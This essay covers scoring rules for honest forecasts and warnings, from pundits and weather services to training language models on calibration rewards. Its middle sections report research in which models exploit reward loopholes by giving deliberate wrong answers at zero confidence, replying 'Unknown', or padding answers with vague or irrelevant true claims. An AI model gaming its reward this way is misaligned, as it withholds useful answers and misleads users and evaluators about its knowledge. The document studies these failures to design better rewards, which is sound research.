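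Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had participants play the expert and the audience, and varied how uncertain the outcome was. As predicted, experts were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. But according to the published version, misreporting was widespread even where the theory allows honesty, so real people may need stronger incentives than the model implies.

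Ottaviani and Sørensen note that explicit payments could restore honesty if outsiders can verify what the expert said. A scoring rule with a published meaning for each word is one way to provide such payments. But the payments have to outweigh the expert's concern for reputation, and a pundit with a television contract may not care much about a Brier score.

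## What language models learn to say under different rewards

A pundit can ignore a Brier score, but developers can train a language model on one. In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, a program gives each answer a number called a reward, and the training makes answers with higher rewards more common. This works whether or not the model has anything like a wish to score well. If "Unknown" gets a higher reward than an educated guess, the model will say "Unknown" more often.

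Most research on how rewards affect what language models say uses short factual questions, because a program can easily check the answers. Paragraphs are harder to score, since a model can fill them with statements too general to be wrong.

### Right-or-wrong grading

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

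Some such errors are hard to avoid in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that this often fails because of how most tests are scored. A correct answer gets 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", gets 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average, at 0.01. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave a little. Developers use these scores to choose their data, their methods and the models they release, so models keep guessing.

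Their remedy is to state the cost of a mistake in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner picks. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. One that is 70% likely is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) An examiner can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and 0 for a mistake.

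Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models from late 2025, using the SimpleQA questions. The models changed their answers when told the scoring rule, without any training. With 1 point deducted for each mistake, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under right-or-wrong grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. With the 1-point penalty stated, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

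The models were still badly overconfident. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points and the models were told this in the question, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to everything.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, and that a scheme with only three possible marks has no separate mark for hedged answers such as "I would guess". A user who reads "I don't know" also can't tell whether the model had a candidate answer it was 70% sure of or no candidate.

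### When a Brier reward backfires

An answer is more informative when the model attaches a confidence to it, such as "Lyon, 40%". The obvious reward is −(q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score with the sign flipped so that higher is better.

This still makes an honest q the best choice for any given answer, but the model also chooses the answer. If its best answer has a 50% chance of being right, reporting that honestly earns −0.25 on average. Even an honest 90% answer averages −0.09. An answer that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, earns 0, the highest reward available. Human forecasters who want to protect their averages have to look for easy questions, but a model can earn the highest reward on any question by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

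Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. The expected reward for an honest report is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by stating its real chance of being right. Its expected score is then p², which rises with p, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.16 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate mistake earns 0.

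The balance between the two parts affects whether an honest report earns more than a deliberate mistake. This table gives the average reward for an honest report under several rules. A deliberate mistake at 0% confidence earns 0 under all of them, so a negative number means the mistake earns more.

| Reward | Formula | 10% answer | 50% answer | 90% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
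| Brier only | −p(1 − p) | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier | p² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + twice Brier | 2p² − p | −0.08 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + log score | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | −0.23 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Twice correctness + Brier | p + p² | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.71 |

The log score works poorly when added to a correctness bonus. With a bonus of 1, a deliberate mistake has a higher expected reward than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A larger bonus lowers that threshold but never removes it, because when the chance of being correct is small enough, the expected log penalty always exceeds the expected bonus. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score if the correctness bonus is large enough, but the log score is unbounded.

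Their reward turns out to be an average of Kalai's tests. Suppose the examiner draws the threshold t at random after the model has stated its confidence c, and counts the answer only if c is above t. If low thresholds are more common, with density 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns on average

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong one loses

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = c².

These are exactly the rewards for correctness plus Brier. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that averaging over thresholds with other weights also never gives a model a reason to answer wrongly. This shows why a stated confidence is more useful than an abstention. A reader who sees "40%" can apply their own threshold instead of relying on the one the model used to abstain.

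### What training with the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest, so the model often had to guess. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by confidence.

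| Training reward | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: right answers | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding honest confidence lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. In a separate run on mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy even less, from 72.9% to 72.7%, and reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Telling the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

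The gain in discrimination was more modest. A model that was right 62% of the time and gave every answer 62% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, about a tenth better. It was also still overconfident on questions it wasn't trained on. When the researchers asked the same question repeatedly and got different answers, the model's confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, though only one could be right.

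*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score without a correctness point and avoids the loophole in another way. The model answers first, and the training then adjusts only how likely it is to say each percentage from 0 to 100. Because the training never rewards one answer over another, a deliberate mistake gains nothing. Across five tests, the average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5. After training on percentages, the models were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones when they had to express their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low". But ConfTuner trains a model only to state its confidence more accurately, not to find better answers.

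### Withheld guesses

Tan and colleagues went looking for the deliberate mistakes that the algebra predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with many different rewards, using two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, and repeated parts of the work with Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. These are the shares of right answers from Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing:

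| Training reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score alone, the model practically stopped giving right answers. The doubled Brier term did less damage, cutting accuracy by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the algebra, since that reward favors a wrong answer only when the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This reply is perfectly calibrated if the grader counts it as wrong, but the user loses a guess that might have been right one time in three.

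It is hard to predict when a model will learn to exploit the loophole. The doubled Brier term did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems, BigMath, but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, DeepMath. The log score did no visible harm once the researchers shrank it to about a fifth of its size. At that size, the loophole remained only for answers with less than about a 1.3% chance of being right.

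Rewards that never favor a mistake mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training, as the theory predicts. The one exception was a hybrid of the Brier and log scores. The model trained with it solved only 33% of the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% under correctness alone. This may be partly because the hybrid's reward for unlikely answers is about p²/2, half that of correctness plus Brier.

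Rewards that all score a model best for honest reporting can still lead it to express different levels of confidence. Some penalize a small overstatement of confidence less than an equally small understatement, and others do the reverse. In most of the tests, models trained with the first kind ended up more overconfident than models trained with the second. A developer who worries about alarmism could therefore choose a reward that penalizes small overstatements more, without giving the model a reason to misreport its confidence.

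### Forecasts with unlikely answers

Under correctness plus Brier, an unlikely answer scores only slightly higher than a mistake. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average. This matters in forecasting, where even the best available answer is often improbable.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn news articles into forecasting questions with short answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. They made about 52,000 questions for training and compared three rewards on 207 others, using Qwen3-8B. The first reward counted only correctness. They call the second "Brier score", but it is Damani's combined reward, which has an expected value of p². The third, their own proposal, adds a second point for correctness, which makes the expected reward p +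 p².

The model trained on correctness alone was so badly calibrated that it would have scored better by giving every answer 0% confidence. The model trained on p² replied "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of samples. The model trained on p + p² did so in about 4% of samples and offered low-confidence guesses instead. It was right more often than the p² model, and its adjusted Brier score was just as good.

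In theory, p² and p + p² favor the same answers and the same honest confidences, but they differ in training. A 10% answer gets eleven times as much reward under p + p², and Chandak and colleagues argue that the tiny reward under p² discourages a model from trying out answers on hard questions. A model that rarely tries them has little chance to learn which ones are right. So a reward can be free of loopholes and still teach a model not to mention unlikely possibilities, which would be a problem in a system that people rely on for warnings.

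For yes-or-no questions, the researchers used the Brier score alone. This is safe because the question fixes the event, so a model asked whether a government will fall by June can't swap in an easier one. A model can do that only when it chooses the claim as well as the probability. People who choose what to warn about can do it too.

### A simulated reader

A paragraph may contain a dozen claims, each with a differently worded hedge. Lehner's team dealt with this in intelligence reports by asking people what probabilities the text implied. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, built a similar idea into training, with programs as the readers:

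1. The researchers take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. The model writes the paragraph, expressing its confidence in words or numbers.
3. A simulated reader, made of two other trained models, lists the answers to the trivia question that it finds in the paragraph and gives each a probability.
4. The paragraph earns the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

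Suppose there are four possible answers. A vague paragraph that leaves the reader with 25% on each earns ln 0.25 = −1.39. A paragraph that leads the reader to put 70% on one answer and 10% on each of the others earns −0.94 on average if those probabilities are accurate. A paragraph that leaves the reader certain of a wrong answer earns minus infinity. The reward is therefore higher for informative paragraphs than for vague ones, and it heavily penalizes bluffing.

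The log score encouraged deliberate mistakes on short answers, but it doesn't here because the trivia question has one correct answer, which the paragraph can't change. If the model gives a wrong answer and says that it's wrong, the reader still doesn't know which answer is right.

Band and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B to express confidence. They had it write many paragraphs on each subject, and another model merged these into one, with more confident wording for claims that appeared more often. After further training with the simulated reader, forecasts based on the model's paragraphs were much better calibrated than forecasts based on paragraphs from a version trained only to be correct, and they were as accurate or more accurate. Human readers' forecasts improved in the same way, and the benefit extended to science questions that the training hadn't covered.

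This method also trains the model to use hedges as the simulated reader interprets them, so the hedges are informative only to people who interpret them the same way. If the simulated reader takes "might" to mean a 50% chance, the model gets the highest reward by saying "might" when the chance is about 50%. A person who takes "might" to mean 10% will then underestimate the chance.

Band and colleagues found a weakness when they tested the models on short biographies and checked each claim separately. Even before training with the simulated reader, the model that had learned from merged paragraphs made more accurate claims than the one trained for correctness. They attributed this to a larger share of less precise claims that still counted as correct. The fully trained model's sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne described his country of birth as uncertain and the details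 of his career as unclear, but called it "certain" that he had had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. Counting correct claims gives that statement as much credit as a correct birthplace.

Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and others that extends confidence training to long answers. The model attaches a confidence to every sentence and receives a log score for each, so readers can see which sentences to doubt. But the model is again choosing its own claims, and a 99% confidence in "Byrne worked in motor racing" would score ln 0.99 = −0.01, almost the maximum. Unless training also rewards substance, the easiest way to score well is to write safe sentences like that one.

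### True statements about something else

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to reward substance directly. They used VeriScore, the fact-checking program, to count the claims in an answer (T) and those that a web search supported (F). Their full reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

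The first term measures precision, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance and general quality. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights λ and μ and tested each version on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, a separate judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
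|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision plus detail gave the highest share of supported claims and the second-highest number of them, but also the lowest win rate. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said details were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

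Adding the relevance reward to precision raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two percentage points. A heavy weight on detail brought the win rate below 50% again. The weight on relevance had not changed, but the model could get more reward by adding facts.

These win rates come from language models' judgments, and Chen and colleagues had no people check the answers. Their reward may also leave hedges unpenalized. If VeriScore skips speculative sentences, a model can again raise its precision by adding "might" to unsupported claims. The detail term stays the same, because it counts only supported claims. Only the relevance judge could lower the reward for this, and it assesses the answer as a whole.

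### Less specific on purpose

Vaguer answers can also help users, provided they ask for them. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, deliberately broadens a model's claims until they are safe to assert. If a model is asked for the largest US city and leans toward Los Angeles, the system has it say "a coastal city" instead of "possibly Los Angeles".

The system samples many answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. It starts with the most common answer and builds larger sets by adding the others, nearest in meaning first. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, for example, 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019, because a range of neighboring years is easier to describe. A language model then writes a claim that covers everything in the set and as little as possible outside it. For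 example, "a coastal city" covers Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago. "I don't know" covers every possible answer, so abstaining is the extreme case of the same process.

The researchers decide how general to make the claims by testing broader versions on questions with known answers. They choose a level at which, with high probability, the average error rate stays below a limit that the user sets. The guarantee covers only the average over many new questions of the same kind, so any single claim may still be wrong. The rewriting is also imperfect. In a small manual check, 81% of the sampled answers that an annotator judged a claim to cover belonged to its set, and the claims covered 91% of the answers that belonged.

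A model with 7 billion parameters made fewer factual errors on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, by answering less specifically. This doesn't mean that it knew more, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately used a measure of factual accuracy that doesn't penalize generality. Under this measure, "a coastal city" counts as fully correct. That answer would help someone deciding whether a city needs a flood plan, but not someone booking a flight there.

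One clear advantage of the broader claim over "possibly Los Angeles" is that it can be wrong. It is false if the largest city is inland, and readers don't have to guess what probability "possibly" stood for. The claim is still vague, but about the event rather than the probability, and everyone can see that. A warning treated this way might change from "hackers could shut down the central bank" to "hackers will disrupt at least one bank this year". The new version is easier to score, but it may leave out the danger that prompted the warning.

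### Paying for information

Asking a model for Kalai's birthday tests which rewards favor informative claims. Suppose the model can tell only that the date is in autumn, which leaves about 91 days. Under right-or-wrong grading, "sometime in autumn" scores zero and a random autumn date scores 1/91 of a point on average, so the model does better by guessing. Adding a Brier score to the correctness reward leads the model to report that its date has about a 1% chance of being right, but "sometime in autumn" still scores zero because the question asks for a day.

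The simulated reader's log score rewards a text for giving the season. A reader who learns nothing gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365, and the text scores −5.9. A reader who learns that it is autumn gives each autumn day 1/91, and the text scores −4.5. If the model bluffs with a date and the reader gives that date 99%, the text scores about −10.4 on average.

On this test, the reader's log score rewards partial knowledge, while correctness plus Brier, with either one or two points for correctness, rewards only the best complete answer. All three still favor informative claims over empty ones. The Brier and log scores alone, applied to claims the model chooses, favor only calibration, as does ConfTuner's training. Precision rewards and Jiang's guarantee favor truth, but something else, such as a relevance judge or a user who sets the permitted error rate, has to keep the claims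 specific.

Even the reader's reward increases only when the model gives information relevant to the questions the developer chose. Band's questions came from trivia quizzes. To train a model to give useful warnings, a developer would need questions that people face when they receive a warning, such as whether a bank's computers will fail badly enough this year to justify buying a backup.

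## Whether a cost on vague warnings would silence useful ones

Suppose a bank's head of security thinks there is a 3% chance of a major computer failure this year. A failure would cost the bank $10 million, and a backup system that would prevent the loss costs $200,000 a year. The bank should buy the backup, because the expected loss without it is $300,000. But by December the warning will probably look mistaken. If the risk stays the same each year, the first failure will take about 33 years on average, and an employer who counts every quiet year as an error will lose patience before then.

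The risk of silencing useful warnings is a serious objection to penalizing vague ones. The person who warns bears the penalty while other people get most of the benefit, so even a small penalty may keep someone quiet. In most years, they lose nothing by staying silent. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, Mackie (2023) compares a well-made warning to fire insurance, which a homeowner isn't wrong to buy even if the house never burns down.

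Any rule that marks a warning wrong just because nothing happened would silence useful warnings. A grader can instead base the penalty for a false alarm on the expense or harm the unnecessary precaution caused.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of a loss L, and let C be the cost of a precaution that prevents it. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens, and someone who doesn't loses pL on average. The precaution is worth taking when

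pL > C, or p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, the probability above which taking the precaution costs less on average than skipping it. The bank's threshold is 2%.

The same costs can be used to score the person who decides whether to warn. If they warn and nothing happens, the bank has spent C unnecessarily. If they stay silent and the computers fail, the bank loses L. Even with perfect foresight it would have paid C for the backup, so the mistake cost it L − C. Dividing both amounts by L gives a penalty of C/L for a false alarm and 1 − C/L for a miss. Correct warnings and correct silences have no penalty.

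Write t for C/L. The expected penalty is (1 − p)t for warning and p(1 − t) for staying silent, so warning is better when

(1 − p)t < p(1 − t).

Both sides contain −pt, which cancels and leaves t < p. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty will therefore warn exactly when the precaution is worth taking.

With a threshold of 2%, the penalty is 0.02 for a false alarm and 0.98 for a miss, which is 49 times as much. The head of security, who puts the probability at 3%, expects a penalty of 0.0194 for warning and 0.0294 for staying silent, so warning is better. If they put it at 1%, the expected penalties would be 0.0198 and 0.0098, and silence would be better. A forecaster who gives 50 warnings, only one of which comes true, gets a total penalty of 0.98, the same as someone who never warned and missed that one disaster.

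The Brier score is much less sensitive to such differences. If each reader acts when the stated probability is above their own threshold, the Brier score is twice the average of this penalty over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, few of which are as low as 2%. Saying 1% when the real chance is 3% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. For the bank, it raises the expected penalty by 0.01, which is 25 times as much. However, the threshold score doesn't distinguish a 3% danger from a 60% danger once the forecaster has warned.

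### Refuting a series of warnings

If a forecaster has published a threshold of 2%, a warning from them means that the chance is at least 2%. Suppose they issue 150 such warnings about independent events and none of the events happens. If every warning was justified, the chance of this was at most 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 4.8%, so a reader has good reason to think that some were unjustified. One event would be unremarkable, since one or none would happen about 20% of the time if each had a 2% chance. Without a threshold, 150 claims that something "could" happen are compatible with no events at all.

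The warnings have to be independent. If 150 banks run the same software, they may all fail or all survive together, so 150 warnings about them count for little more than one. Few individuals issue 150 warnings about separate dangers, although an agency might. The test also requires more warnings as the threshold falls. At 0.1%, it takes nearly 3,000 warnings without an event to reach the same level of doubt.

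### Tiered weather warnings

Weather services issue enough warnings to use such scores. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021), by three researchers at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, extends the threshold score to warnings with several levels. In its example, a service issues a "heavy rainfall" warning for more than 50 millimeters in a day and a "very heavy rainfall" warning for more than 100. At the 50-millimeter line, the penalty is 0.25 for a false alarm and 0.75 for a miss, so the service should warn once the chance of exceeding 50 millimeters reaches 25%. Errors at the 100-millimeter line count four times as much, and a forecast that is wrong about both lines gets both penalties.

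| Forecast | Up to 50 mm falls | 50–100 mm falls | More than 100 mm falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Very heavy | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

The forecaster does best by issuing the highest warning whose threshold the rain has more than a 25% chance of crossing. If the rain has a 40% chance of crossing 50 millimeters, the threshold for "heavy", and a 20% chance of crossing 100, the threshold for "very heavy", the best warning is "heavy". Its expected penalty is 0.75, compared with 0.90 for no warning and 0.95 for "very heavy".

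Taggart and colleagues applied this score to two years of forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, comparing an automated system with the Bureau's official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand. The average penalties were almost equal, but the errors were very different. Of the 524 occasions when more than 50 millimeters of rain fell, the automated system missed 296 and the official forecasts missed 178. The official forecasts also produced 531 false alarms, compared with 205 from the automated system. Warning only when the stated probability was above 34% would have improved the official forecasts' score by 7%, which suggests that their probabilities were somewhat too high.

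Some common ways of judging warnings silence useful ones. The Bureau's yearly target for fire-weather warnings is to catch at least 70% of events while keeping false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. Suppose that late in the year a region has caught well over 70% of events, but half its warnings were false alarms. As Taggart and colleagues point out, the forecasters' best chance of meeting the target is then to warn only when an event is nearly certain. The Gerrity score, a popular alternative, encourages too many warnings. With two categories, forecasters score best by warning whenever the probability of an event is above its base rate. For a very rare event, that could mean warning at a probability of 1%, however expensive the precaution is.

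A public service also has to choose one threshold for everyone, even though some responses to a warning, such as closing a port, cost far more than others, such as bringing in the laundry. Taggart and colleagues recommend consulting the public on where to set it. They also expect that early warnings will often need a higher threshold than later ones, so that the service has to withdraw fewer of them.

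### Losses with no typical size

The action threshold depends on L, and for some disasters nobody knows L even roughly. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, bases a broader criticism of yes-or-no forecasting on this problem. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. The two are compatible if, for example, the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 5%. A forecast of "up" will then usually be right, but a bet on a fall gains 0.8% on average.

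The gap between being right and doing well grows when losses are "fat-tailed", meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the total. In such distributions the chance that a loss exceeds K falls roughly as K^(−a), and the average size of the losses above K is

K × a/(a − 1).

When a is 1.16, the value at which 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, losses above K average more than seven times K. Under a normal distribution, losses in the worst 1% average only about 1.15 times K.

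Suppose the bank defines a bad failure as one that costs at least $10 million, and its losses follow the 80/20 pattern. The average bad failure then costs about $72 million. If the backup would prevent all of that loss, the action threshold falls from 2% to about 0.3%. A bank that still used the 2% threshold would wrongly skip the backup after a perfectly calibrated forecast of 1%.

Taleb concludes that words such as "collapse" and "disaster" can't stand for a single event, because fat-tailed losses have no typical size. In 2007 the investment bank Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a collapse in real estate. It correctly predicted that prices would fall but still lost money, because its bets were set up to gain from a mild decline and lose heavily from a severe one. The Brier score doesn't reflect the size of such a loss, because the penalty on one forecast is never more than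 1. Taleb also argues that, under some distributions, a good record on yes-or-no questions is likely a sign of bad results.

In a later paper, Taleb and colleagues called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade", saying that the researchers claimed to assess extreme risks through tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the researchers had never claimed this. IARPA's tournaments asked about the near future so that forecasters would get quick feedback on their accuracy. The organizers also chose events that experts gave a 10–90% chance, so that the questions would be neither too easy nor too hard.

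Their more important reply is that a forecaster's accuracy is separate from the threshold for raising an alarm. Any forecaster can catch more disasters by warning more often, but accurate forecasters can do it with fewer false alarms. In the paper's illustrative figures, ordinary forecasters who catch 84% of events also raise alarms on 67% of the occasions when nothing happens, compared with 50% for superforecasters. Taleb wants societies to set a very low threshold for dangers that could ruin them, and better forecasters would reduce the number of false alarms under that policy.

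Tetlock and colleagues also argue that nobody can decide on precautions without judging probabilities, at least tacitly. Taleb's side accepts that some risk claims are frivolous. If the size of an imagined disaster alone justified a precaution, anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. To reject such a story, people have to judge it too improbable, and it is better to do that openly. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done differently in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. By the formula above, every precaution with a threshold between 1% and 10% would have become worth taking.

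But they expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and they concede that nobody had tested how well those methods work on extreme risks. It could take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about such events.

Taleb's argument is a convincing criticism of asking one yes-or-no question about a danger of unknown size. But it doesn't support going back to "could", which gives neither the size nor the probability. The head of security could instead give separate probabilities for losses above $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and a grader could weight them the way Taggart and colleagues weight rainfall. Taleb points out that no finite set of yes-or-no bets fully matches an open-ended loss, so the score still wouldn't capture the largest losses.

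### Judging forecasts only after disasters

Penalties can silence people only if someone also scores forecasts for the years when nothing bad happened. Often nobody does, and people discuss forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards forecasters who always predict calamity. If a grader looks only at years with a financial crash, someone who predicts a crash every year has a perfect record.

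The effect persists when forecasters predict a quantity. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. An honest forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. An "extremist" knew it too but added 2.5 to every forecast, a very large exaggeration on this scale. Over all outcomes, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

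A similar reversal appeared in real data. Of four models that predicted US inflation and economic growth between 1985 and 2011, the one that did best over all quarters looked worse than a simple baseline when only the most extreme tenth of quarters were scored. Lerch and colleagues also cite Denrell and Fang's study of the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, in which the forecasters who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do badly overall.

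Forecasters who don't exaggerate can face severe consequences. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public before an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. Someone who had predicted an earthquake every week would not have been tried for this. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise observes that an exaggerated forecast does its author no harm until a disaster happens, and then brings "great personal benefit".

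Incentives can therefore lead forecasters to warn too rarely or too often. An employee who reports to the same manager every year has reason to keep quiet about a 3% danger, while a pundit whose audience looks back only after a crash has reason to predict one constantly. Lerch and colleagues propose scoring every forecast, including those for quiet periods. A grader may assess all the 3% forecasts as a separate group, because the forecaster chose that number before the outcome, but may not do the same with all the forecasts that preceded disasters. Under the threshold score, if one failure occurs in a century, someone who warns the bank every year has a total penalty of 1.98, and someone who never warns has 0.98. If three failures occur, the totals are 1.94 and 2.94.

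### Fewer tornado warnings after Joplin

US tornado forecasters warned of a smaller share of tornadoes in advance after they came under pressure to reduce false alarms. Brooks and Correia, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, tracked warnings from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about in advance rose from 26% to 70% by 2011. That spring a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, and calls for fewer false alarms followed. From 2013 to 2016 the share was only about 50%.

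By Brooks and Correia's measures, the forecasters were about as good as before at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones, but they seemed to want stronger evidence before warning. Most of the newly missed tornadoes were weak. Warnings of severe thunderstorms, which had not come under the same pressure, barely changed. Brooks and Correia inferred the forecasters' motives from these statistics, and a switch to shorter warnings in the same year also affected the numbers. Still, this is fairly good evidence that pressure against false alarms suppresses correct warnings. In their model of conditions around 2011, reducing the share of warnings that are false alarms by one percentage point reduces the share of tornadoes caught by about two points.

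### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Losing some warnings might be justified if false alarms make people ignore later warnings. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have many cases to study, but they disagree about whether this effect exists.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found more casualties in regions where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio went with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They didn't observe whether people took shelter. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings were false, and the meteorologist James Spann told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a high false-alarm ratio "killed people" in 2011.

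For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 residents within a month of 17 tornadoes and false alarms about what they had done. In the researchers' model, residents of counties with a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher had about 18% lower odds of doing anything in response. But people's impressions of how common false alarms were didn't predict their behavior, and nearly two-thirds thought false alarms were very rare in their area. It's hard to see how false alarms could deter people who hadn't noticed them. Only about 11% of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

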